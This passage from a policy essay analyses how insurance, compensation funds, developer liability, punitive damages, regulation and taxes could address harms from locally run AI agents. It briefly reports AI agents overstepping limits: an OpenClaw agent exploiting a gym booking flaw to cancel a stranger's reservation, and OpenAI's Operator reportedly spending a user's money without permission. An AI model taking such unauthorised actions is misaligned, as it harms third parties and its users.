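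The Insurance Research Council's *14 Percent of U.S. Drivers Were Uninsured in 2022, IRC Estimates* (2023) reports that the share of uninsured drivers ranged from 5.9% in Wyoming to 25.2% in the District of Columbia. Differences in income, premiums and enforcement could contribute, so the figures don't show how much stricter checks would achieve. But even in Wyoming, about one driver in 17 is uninsured, although cars have plates and drivers have licenses. Compliance would probably be lower with a duty to insure AI agents, because software has no visible presence like a car's.

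Some people don't know that they have to insure. In a British survey reported in the Motor Insurers' Bureau's *New research shows young drivers most likely to be accidentally uninsured*, a quarter of drivers aged 18 to 24 didn't know that any vehicle used on public roads needs insurance. People who run local agents may be even less aware of a duty to insure, because they can install OpenClaw without passing the kind of test that drivers must take.

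### Firms, private individuals and operators abroad

A registered firm is the easiest operator to reach because it has an address, a bank account and annual filings, and its owners want to stay in business. A fine for running an uninsured agent could matter more to the landscaper than the remote chance of a flood. If the fine is $2,000 and an inspection or a bank check would catch her one year in ten, going without a policy costs her $200 a year on average, more than the $130 premium. The fine also works even if no one is hurt, so it avoids most of the five steps.

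A private individual doesn't file an annual report and may never link an agent to a bank account. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun seems to have needed only a virtual machine, some model subscriptions and a few free accounts. With a downloaded model at home, the operator wouldn't need the subscriptions. In that case, platforms are almost the only place to check for insurance. Many individuals also have little money, so a victim may recover nothing even if the operator is traced.

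A court in the victim's country may have no power over an operator abroad, or no practical way to collect from him, even if he is known and solvent. But he may need access to local banks, shops and platforms, which could require a deposit or a policy from an insurer that will pay claims in that country. As with automated vehicles in Britain, the insurer could pay the victim first and then pursue the person responsible. These requirements would not affect a foreign agent that breaks into a system without asking for access.

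The duty to insure would therefore work best for firms, which are also the operators most likely to be careful and to pay. It could even push work toward uninsured operators. A landscaper who has to buy a policy might instead hire a freelancer abroad whose uninsured agent does her invoicing for less. To prevent this, the rule would need to hold her liable for agents she hires as well as those she runs.

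### A fund for victims nobody pays

Someone still has to bear the losses that uninsured and unknown operators cause. D'Souza's *New Report Explores Liability for Agentic AI* summarizes three approaches from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The "stick" is ordinary liability. The "carrot" gives immunity from liability in return for good safety practices. The "net" is a fund that pays victims quickly without deciding who was at fault. As an example of harm, the group's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI's early agent Operator spent a user's money without permission.

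In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates the victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. Motor insurers fund it through a levy and pass the cost on to insured drivers in their premiums. A similar fund for agents could pay the clinic even if nobody ever found out whose software opened the valve.

The levy would deter very little, because the uninsured owners who cause the fund's losses don't pay it. It also makes compliance more expensive as more owners go uninsured. Suppose 10,000 owners run sprinkler agents that each cause $100 of expected harm a year. If 15% are uninsured and pay nothing, the fund needs $150,000 a year, or about $18 from each of the 8,500 insured owners. If half are uninsured, the fund needs $500,000, and each insured owner pays $100 on top of a $130 premium.

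A flat levy also charges the owner of a supervised agent as much as the owner of an unsupervised one. A levy proportional to each owner's premium would track risk as closely as the premium does. Evidence from Michigan's fuel stations suggests that linking charges to risk can matter, but it affects only the owners who pay.

A government could reach the others by charging for something every operator needs, such as a powerful graphics card. The charge would be hard to avoid, but it would barely reflect risk, because a gamer would pay the same as someone whose agent controls a water supply.

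A fund can deter operators more by pursuing them than by paying victims. After paying, it could take over the victim's claim against the operator, which a single victim may not find worth pursuing. It could also combine evidence from many cases. If ten victims each had one fragment of evidence about the same account, an investigator with all ten might find the owner. The fund would also have to guard against invented claims, since when an agent can't be traced, there is no operator to dispute them.

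### Making the developer pay the rest

Under *residual developer liability*, the operator pays first and the developer pays whatever the operator can't. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) analyzes this rule for products such as guns and lawnmowers. In the model, identical manufacturers compete on price and safety. Buyers can see how safe the products are, and they decide how many to buy and how carefully to use them.

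If buyers can pay for all the harm they cause, making them alone liable gives the ideal result. They take care, they are willing to pay extra for a safer product, and they buy only as much as is worthwhile once they count the harm. If they can't pay for all of it, they are too careless, manufacturers have too little reason to make products safer, and people buy too much.

Residual liability corrects two of the three problems. In Shavell's notation, the buyer still expects to pay p·min(h, A). The manufacturer expects to pay the rest,

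p·(h − min(h, A)).

The two amounts add up to p·h, the whole expected harm. A competitive manufacturer adds its share to the price, so the buyer's total cost reflects the full risk. The manufacturer also gains from making the product safer, since it and the buyer together bear all the harm. Hay and Spier show that this is the best strict liability rule if buyers are alike in their wealth and in the harm they tend to cause.

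If a company sells the sprinkler agent, the landscaper expects to pay $2 a year for floods and the company expects to pay $98, which it adds to the annual price. She no longer buys the agent if it is worth only $50 to her, and the company saves $49 a year per customer if it halves the risk of a flood. Hay and Spier note that compulsory insurance, by contrast, can correct how much people buy but doesn't by itself make users more careful or products safer. An insurer could partly fix this by charging less for reliable models.

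The landscaper herself would be no more careful. She has no more to lose than before, so sign-off still saves her only $1 a year. Residual liability would lead to more human approval only if the company built in an approval step that she couldn't remove.

The rule can also backfire when some users are more careful than others. Suppose none of them has any assets. One hundred careful users each value an agent at $60 a year and cause $10 of harm, while one hundred careless users each value it at $200 and cause $190. The seller can't tell them apart. If everyone bought the agent, harm would average $100 per user, so the seller would have to charge at least that. The careful users would leave, and the price would rise to $190, which the careless users would pay.

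If the agent is free and its developer isn't liable, everyone uses it, and the benefits exceed the harm by $6,000 a year. Under residual liability, only the careless users remain, and the gain falls to $1,000. Hay and Spier find that this can happen when the most harmful users are the least sensitive to price. If harmful users are the first to leave as prices rise, residual liability works better than making only users liable.

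They add in a footnote that similar results hold if users have plenty of money but little chance of being held responsible. That seems to fit local agents well. If victims can find the operator in only one case out of five, the developer would pay in the other four. But in those four the victim has to show which model the agent used, and the evidence is on the missing operator's computer. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several models, so even a court willing to hold a developer liable might not have known which one.

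### Why a free download breaks the result

Hay and Spier's rule works partly by raising the product's price. Open-weight models are free to download, so a developer can't add $98 a year for each owner who connects one to a valve. It could absorb the cost, start charging, or stop releasing weights.

A large company might well absorb the residual liability. Suppose one in 1,000 of gpt-oss-120b's 3 million monthly downloads ends up controlling sprinklers without supervision. A month's downloads would then produce 3,000 such agents and $294,000 of expected residual liability a year. OpenAI could easily pay that, although a shared flaw that opened every valve at once would cost far more. A university laboratory might stop publishing models instead. If the company pays, the landscaper still gets the agent free and has no new reason to use it less.

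The company still has a reason to make the model safer, but only through changes that remain after owners download it. Owners have a reason to remove refusals or approval prompts that slow them down, but not an improvement that makes the model confuse fewer customers. Residual liability could therefore reduce mistakes by local agents while doing little to keep people in charge of them.

It would also apply only to new releases from developers a court can reach. Copies already on private machines would keep working, and an owner could switch to a model from a country that doesn't enforce the rule. If domestic developers moved their models onto their own servers in response, they could charge for use and cut off dangerous customers. The rule would then work as Hay and Spier describe, but only because those developers had stopped releasing the local models it was meant to govern.

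### Should open releases be exempt?

The EU's product liability directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues against any general exception of this kind. In his view, it relies on the now-discredited theory of charitable immunity, under which hospitals and other charities didn't have to pay for injuries they caused. A hospital that treats the poor for free still has to treat them carefully. He would apply the same rule to someone who gives away an AI model, because generosity and public benefit don't remove the ordinary reasons to require care.

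Choi's argument supports a duty of care, which is much narrower than residual liability. A developer that tested its model properly before release could meet that duty and owe the clinic nothing. A developer that knew of a serious flaw and released the model anyway could still be liable.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, also prefers negligence as the main rule for developers, partly because it can take account of benefits to other people. This is a strong point in favor of open releases, because a developer that gives away a useful model earns little from it and might withhold a model that does more good than harm if it had to pay for all the harm. He treats open-source release as one of the activities that product liability may not cover, which makes the negligence rule more important there.

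He would strengthen negligence law in two ways that could help victims of local agents. First, developers would owe a duty of care to prevent purely financial or emotional harm if their model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Second, if a model's behavior closely resembles an intentional wrong or a crime, or plainly falls short of the safety people can expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness.

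The bakery might benefit from both changes. Taking €18,000 from a stranger's account looks a lot like theft, even though the software only confused two names. The developer could reply that the landscaper gave its model access to her debits and switched off the approvals. A jury would have to decide whether a careful developer could have prevented the mistake.

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing software Drupal, would hold whoever controlled each choice responsible for it. In *Responsibility follows control*, he assigns training, testing and the decision to release to the model's developer. The site that distributes the weights is responsible for where the files come from and whether they are intact. Whoever builds the model into a product is responsible for its permissions, logs and approval steps, and users are responsible for deliberate misuse. He compares this to drink-driving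 rules, which apply to drivers but can also make a bar liable for serving someone visibly drunk.

Buytaert favors open weights and thinks a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the model makes mass-casualty or similar harm much easier, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. His bar analogy also shows why developers of open-weight models are hard to hold responsible for a particular user. A bartender can see that a customer is drunk, but the developer never sees who downloads the weights or what those people do with them.

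His division leaves out users who are careless rather than malicious. The landscaper didn't deliberately misuse the agent, but she chose its permissions and turned off its approval step. In those respects she was building the product, so the principle would make her responsible for the flood. That doesn't solve her lack of money. If the developer had been careful, the clinic would receive her firm's $20,000 and still be $980,000 short, unless an insurer or a fund paid the rest.

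## What can liability not reach?

Liability deters an operator only if somebody has a claim and a reason to bring it. If an agent costs a million people a few dollars each, none of them has much reason to sue. Someone who loses a job to software usually has no claim, because courts don't treat that loss as a legal injury. An agent that makes no mistakes gives nobody a claim, however much work its owner has given it.

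### Harm too small to sue over

In 2026 an Australian named Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class when he asked his OpenClaw agent whether he could move up. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System*, the gym's software didn't check whether users were cancelling their own reservations, and the agent cancelled that of the person at the top of the list. Andrew asked it to undo this, but it couldn't. Axios reported that this person lost a place in the class itself, but a notice from ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence agency, mentions only a place on the waiting list, and Business Today's *AI assistant hacks gym booking system in first known Australian autonomous cyberattack* says Andrew moved from fourth to third.

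The agent ran on Anthropic's hosted model Claude, but a downloaded model could do the same thing. The stranger lost, at most, a gym class. IBTimes UK found no sign that anyone told them why their booking had disappeared, and even a member who knew would be unlikely to hire a lawyer over it. Criminal law doesn't solve this either, because although three offences in Australia's Criminal Code cover this kind of conduct, a prosecutor would have to prove that Andrew knew the access or the change was unauthorised. No one has reported any charges.

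*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes the general problem that liability may not deter harms too small to sue over. Suppose an injurer could prevent a harm with a precaution that costs one hundredth as much as the harm, but suing would cost victims more than the harm itself. Victims don't sue, so the injurer doesn't take the precaution. If victims had a reason to sue, the injurer would take the precaution, and neither the harm nor the lawsuit would occur.

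Multiplying damages to make up for injurers who escape liability doesn't necessarily help. If someone loses a gym class worth $20, even five times that amount won't pay for a lawyer, and no multiplier works if nobody ever sues.

### Class actions, fixed damages and public enforcement

Suppose a two-person company collects membership fees for gyms across the United States, and its agent submits a million direct debits twice. The banks reject the duplicates but charge each member a $3 fee, so the members lose $3 million in total. Someone who glanced at the batch before it went out would probably have stopped it.

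A *class action* lets one lawsuit settle the claims of everyone in the same position. In a US federal court, the judge usually has to find that the questions the members share outweigh the individual ones. That is easy to show here, because one mistake harmed every member in the same way. If the law lets them claim for a purely financial loss, lawyers who receive a quarter of the $3 million award earn $750,000. The members may see little of the rest, because sending each $3 payment costs a good part of that amount, but the deterrent depends on how much the company pays, regardless of who receives it.

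The lawyers also need a defendant who can pay. If the company owns only $50,000, their quarter is $12,500 and they won't take the case. Compulsory insurance would pay the victims and also make the lawsuit worth bringing, because a $1 million policy raises the lawyers' share to $250,000. Insurance wouldn't help ten thousand gym members who each lose a place to a different owner's agent, because they have no common defendant even though their complaints are similar.

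A legislature can also make small claims worthwhile by fixing the damages in advance. Under the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act, people can claim $500 for each illegal automated call, however little harm it did them. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that the act's limits on artificial voices apply to AI-generated voices. If the landscaper's agent uses such a voice to call 200 households with advertising they never agreed to receive, she could owe $100,000, five times what her firm owns.

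Fixed damages only help people who know that something happened to them, and the person at the top of the gym's waiting list apparently didn't. The Constitution also limits who can claim them in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for the false entries, because the others had suffered no concrete harm. Congress therefore can't simply offer $500 to anyone who finds an unsupervised agent and sues its owner in federal court.

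Public authorities don't need an injured plaintiff. A state attorney general could sue the billing company over the duplicate debits and seek a penalty, even if every member had forgotten about the $3. But public lawyers have limited time and tend to spend it on large cases. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach. The gym got a government notice, in which ASD recommended that individuals use agents only for low-risk tasks and have a person review and approve the agents' actions, especially where other people could be affected. Andrew would pay nothing if he ignored this sensible advice.

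### Harm too large to pay for

If the harm is large enough, even a leading AI company can't pay the damages. Gabriel Weil, writing in Noema, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts award *punitive damages*, which exceed the victim's loss, to collect earlier, or "pull forward", some of the liability that nobody could collect after a catastrophe. Courts would add them when an AI system causes a harm that is small enough to pay for but could easily have been much worse. He explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the aim is for developers and deployers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

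Suppose a company's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, an expected harm of $10 million a year. If the company and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion, they expect to pay only $1 million a year, and the other $9 million has no effect on their decisions. Suppose the weakness that could cause the disaster also has a 10% chance each year of causing a minor accident that does $2 million of harm. If the court adds $90 million in punitive damages after the minor accident, the company expects to pay another $9 million a year, which makes up the shortfall.

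The calculation depends on minor accidents happening before a disaster. If the minor accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the punitive damages would have to be $9 billion, nearly everything the company and its insurers could pay. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that the method fails for dangers that are unlikely to cause minor accidents first. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also concedes that companies might learn to prevent the minor accidents without making the disaster less likely. He would therefore make damages depend heavily on how closely the two are linked, so that a company pays most where preventing the minor accident would also help to prevent the disaster.

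American courts would have to change their approach to do this. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. The $90 million in the example is 45 times the harm.

The proposal fits developers and large companies much better than people who run local agents. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk in which Weil would combine the proposal with strict liability and with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. The landscaper couldn't pay $90 million or the cost of the disaster. Insurance may not help, because American law sometimes forbids insuring against punitive damages, as Shavell notes. If 10,000 firms run a model with the same hidden flaw, the first flood is evidence of a problem with the model.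 A court that made the landscaper pay for the danger across all 10,000 firms would punish her for a flaw she didn't create and couldn't see.

### Losses that courts don't count

The landscaper might also dismiss her part-time bookkeeper once the agent has taken over the invoices. If the bookkeeper earned $15,000 a year, she would lose far more than the bakery did, but she would have no tort claim for the lost income.

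Negligence liability doesn't reach job losses, partly because it requires a duty of care toward the person who suffers the loss. Weil and colleagues describe the general duty as one to prevent foreseeable physical injuries, and losing a job isn't a physical injury. Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason that the law doesn't specifically forbid. Employment law entitles many European employees to notice or redundancy pay, whether or not anyone was careless.

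Courts also limit claims for purely financial loss, the rule that hindered the bakery's claim. One such loss can lead to others with no clear stopping point. When the bakery closes for three days, the café that buys its bread loses customers, and the café's waiter loses tips. In a 1931 case about careless accountants, the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". One business's loss is also often another's gain. If the café's customers eat across the street instead, making the landscaper pay for the café's lost sales would overstate the harm to the town as a whole.

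Automation has effects like these on a much larger scale. If the agent lets the landscaper charge less, a rival loses customers to her, and her customers save money. The law treats that as competition. A strict liability statute wouldn't change the result unless it defined lost work as harm, and legislators would then have to explain why a firm should be liable for using an agent but not for using a better mower.

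Making the landscaper compensate the bookkeeper wouldn't bring back sign-off either, because the bookkeeper loses her job even if the owner approves every payment. Compensation would discourage both supervised and unsupervised automation, and a firm that had already paid it would have no further reason to keep anyone approving the agent's actions.

Legislators have so far asked for information instead. From January 2027, a California law, SB 951, will require employers who must give notice of mass layoffs to say whether automation is wholly or substantially the cause. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, they must list the affected occupations, the functions they are automating and the type of technology, and the state will publish summaries. SB 951 provides no compensation, and California's layoff-notice law applies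 only to workplaces of at least 75 people, so the bookkeeper's dismissal wouldn't appear in the summaries.

Lost skills are even harder to sue over. The landscaper may forget how her own accounts work, but she caused that loss herself. If firms no longer hire beginners, a young bookkeeper who never gets a first job can't show which firm would have trained her. The loss of human influence that concerns Kulveit and colleagues affects everyone, and US federal courts refuse to hear grievances that a plaintiff shares equally with the whole public.

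*Public nuisance*, a claim about interference with rights that the public holds in common, would be a difficult way around this. Axios reports that a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT include allegations of a "dangerous public nuisance", but the doctrine traditionally protects things like clean water and open roads. Courts would first have to invent a public right to be needed. The claim would also concern the whole economy, with no particular operator to blame.

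Weil, who wants liability at the center of AI governance, thinks it can't realistically address harms that come from the structure of society or through long chains of causes, such as AI-generated misinformation that affects an election. He adds that it has little effect on governments, which are often immune from lawsuits and whose officials respond more to politics than to costs. A tax office that replaced its staff with local agents would therefore have little to fear from liability, though Kulveit and colleagues worry about states that no longer depend on their citizens' work.

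### Agents that work well

The main example in Fagan's *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) is an email newsletter that runs itself. Software collects articles from the web, arranges them, sends them to subscribers and takes their payments. Fagan, a law professor, sees no insurmountable barrier to running such a business indefinitely without human oversight.

He writes that every corporation today still relies on managers' discretion, because circumstances change in ways that nobody can compute in advance. He expects owners to separate out the routines that software can handle and govern them by fixed instructions in a charter or contract. A manager would then resemble a trustee who protects property more than a director who makes business decisions. He bases his argument on the premise that full automation "may eventually become both efficient and commonplace" in some fields, and he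 offers no measurements of how far firms have automated.

If the newsletter doesn't defame anyone or charge the wrong card, its owner owes no damages. Insuring the newsletter would also cost very little, even if no person had read an issue since the first.

### When is regulation better than liability?

Governments can also act before any harm occurs, by setting safety rules and checking that people follow them. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

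A firm that runs a local agent knows more than a regulator about some parts of the risk and less about others. The landscaper knows what half an hour of her time is worth and which customers she would recognize by name, details that a regulator setting one approval rule for every firm would often get wrong. But she knows little about how often the agent makes serious mistakes, because she can learn almost nothing from a month without an error. A regulator that collected incident reports from thousands of firms could estimate this far better, and could warn everyone about a flaw in a particular model.

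Whether a firm can pay for the harm its AI agent causes depends on what the agent controls. A small firm can pay for a misdirected invoice, so liability can work as a deterrent there. But if the agent controls a clinic's water valves, it could cause a flood that the firm can't pay for. That favors a rule set in advance, such as a limit on how long software may leave a valve open.

The chance of a lawsuit is good for the bakery, poor for the gym member, and close to nil for a million people who lose $3 each. It is also poor where victims can't trace the operator. Regulation is in principle the better tool where a lawsuit is unlikely, but an inspector has the same trouble finding an agent on a private computer as a victim does, and may not know where to look without a victim's complaint.

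Administrative cost is the strongest argument for liability. Courts act only after harm, while a regulator has to check people whose agents never hurt anyone. Suppose a million firms run sprinkler agents, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a $1 million flood. They would cause about $100 million of harm a year, and sign-off would prevent half of it. Inspecting every firm once a year at $200 each would cost $200 million, four times as much as the inspections could save. Lawsuits are also expensive, but only about 100 firms would face one in a typical year.

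These considerations suggest liability for agents that handle invoices, and a few simple limits, backed by insurance, for agents that control equipment. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better, because regulators lack information and liability fails when injurers can't pay or don't face a lawsuit. But his analysis is about preventing accidents, so a legislature can't use it to decide how much human approval to preserve when the agent makes no mistakes.

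### The case for a narrower tort law

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, would prefer to rely less on tort law. He argues that many important American technologies developed with limited exposure to lawsuits, including rockets, cell phone towers and especially software, whose makers disclaim responsibility in their license terms. Judges and juries created much of modern product liability without any legislature voting on it, and he fears they could extend it to AI in the same way. He compares such lawsuits to a casino where a lucky few win large settlements.

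He doesn't think AI companies can simply defend the status quo. One compromise he considers is a regulator whose approval would protect developers from some or all liability. Another is a negligence rule that protects companies from lawsuits if they follow industry best practice. His more adventurous idea is to let AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent, with generous terms for a florist and stricter ones for a hospital. The contract could also provide for injured outsiders, and developers who took part would be shielded from tort claims.

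A reader of the newsletter replied that contracts don't settle the main question, which is what happens to someone who never agreed to one. If a careless developer doesn't pay for the harm, the injured stranger bears the loss, although the developer could have prevented it more easily. The reader also pointed out that high legal costs hurt victims as well as developers, and are a reason to make lawsuits cheaper.

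That objection is even stronger for local agents. Ball's contract needs an AI company to share the risk, and a landscaper who downloads a free model has no such company to contract with. The bakery has no contract with either of them. Ball's rocket example also supports compulsory insurance better than a general waiver. US law requires launch companies to insure against harm to the public, up to $500 million, and the government may pay for losses above the required cover.

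Ball accepts that his contracts wouldn't deal with catastrophes. He is persuaded by evidence that liability does little to prevent them anyway, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. If he is right, Weil's punitive damages might still work, since they would follow ordinary-sized accidents, which managers do think about.

### Charging for delegation itself

A government that wants people to keep approving agents' actions could impose a charge when approval is missing, even if no one was harmed. The charge wouldn't shrink as agents improve. Three ways to impose this charge differ mainly in who would notice a violation.

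| Instrument | What triggers it | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Harm that a victim can prove | The victim |
| Fine per unsupervised decision | Any listed action without sign-off, even a correct one | An auditor, if one visits |
| Tax on automated operation | Any unsupervised use, which stays legal | A company that hosts the model, or a bank |
| California's rule on firing | Discipline or dismissal that no person has corroborated | The employee |

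An agent takes too many small steps for anyone to count its decisions, so a fine would need a list of the actions it covers. Payments are the easiest to count. Suppose an auditor has a 5% chance of examining the landscaper's records in any year and can fine her for every unapproved payment in that year. The fine would have to exceed $40 per payment to make a $2 check worthwhile. For 2,500 payments that is $100,000, but her firm can lose no more than $20,000. She therefore expects to lose $1,000 a year by skipping checks that would cost her $5,000. The auditor would have to visit one firm in four every year to make the checks worthwhile for her.

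A tax on unapproved payments would let the firm skip approval if it paid the tax. In the invoice example, after errors become ten times rarer, a $2 check saves the firm only 25 cents in damages under strict liability for everything. A tax of more than $1.75 on each unapproved payment would give the firm reason to keep the check. A 50-cent tax wouldn't, but it would raise $1,250 a year from the firm, which the government could spend on training people to do the work.

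The company that hosts a model could measure its customers' use and collect the tax, as shops collect sales tax. Nobody could do this for a model running in the landscaper's office, so the tax would give owners a reason to switch to downloaded models. Banks could collect a tax on payments that software starts, but only if owners gave their agents separate logins, and that tax would not cover anything an agent does without moving money.

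Fagan writes that if a tax-filing service has no traceable owner, its income may go untaxed, and it can undercut competitors who pay tax. Over time, the hidden services could drive out the honest ones. He suggests bounties for people who take control of ownerless AI systems. A government could similarly reward employees who report unsupervised agents, though people working alone at home have no employees to report them.

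California has gone furthest with an outright prohibition, although it covers only one kind of decision. SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). An employer may rely primarily on such a system if a person corroborates the result from the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. If the person can't corroborate the result, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. These terms are milder than the description in CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*, which calls the law a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

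The rule takes effect on 1 July 2027 and has no exemption for small firms or for software on private computers, so it would apply to the landscaper and her four employees. It does not cover hiring and promotion, which were part of a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, according to the National Law Review. It also exempts some defense and aviation work, and workplaces whose union contracts waive the rule and provide comparable protections.

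Unlike a liability rule, SB 947 applies even if the employee deserved to be fired. It also defines human review as more than a click, since the reviewer has to find support for the decision. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Reversing the burden of proof in the same way would help to expose empty approvals under conditional strict liability.

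The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If corroborating a dismissal takes an hour of someone's time at $40, the penalty alone justifies that expense for the employer when the chance of having to pay it exceeds 8%. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and they may also seek punitive damages and legal fees in court. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages themselves, so a fired employee depends on an official to take up the case.

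Violations are still hard to detect. An employer that relies primarily on software must tell the employee so in a written notice, but one that ignores the law won't send it, and the employee may never learn how the decision was made. An employee who has just lost a job does have a strong reason to ask, though, and so would someone refused a loan or an apartment by an agent. Rules like California's could extend to those decisions. They would work much less well for the landscaper's invoices, because a supplier whom her agent pays correctly and on time has no reason to ask whether she approved the payment.
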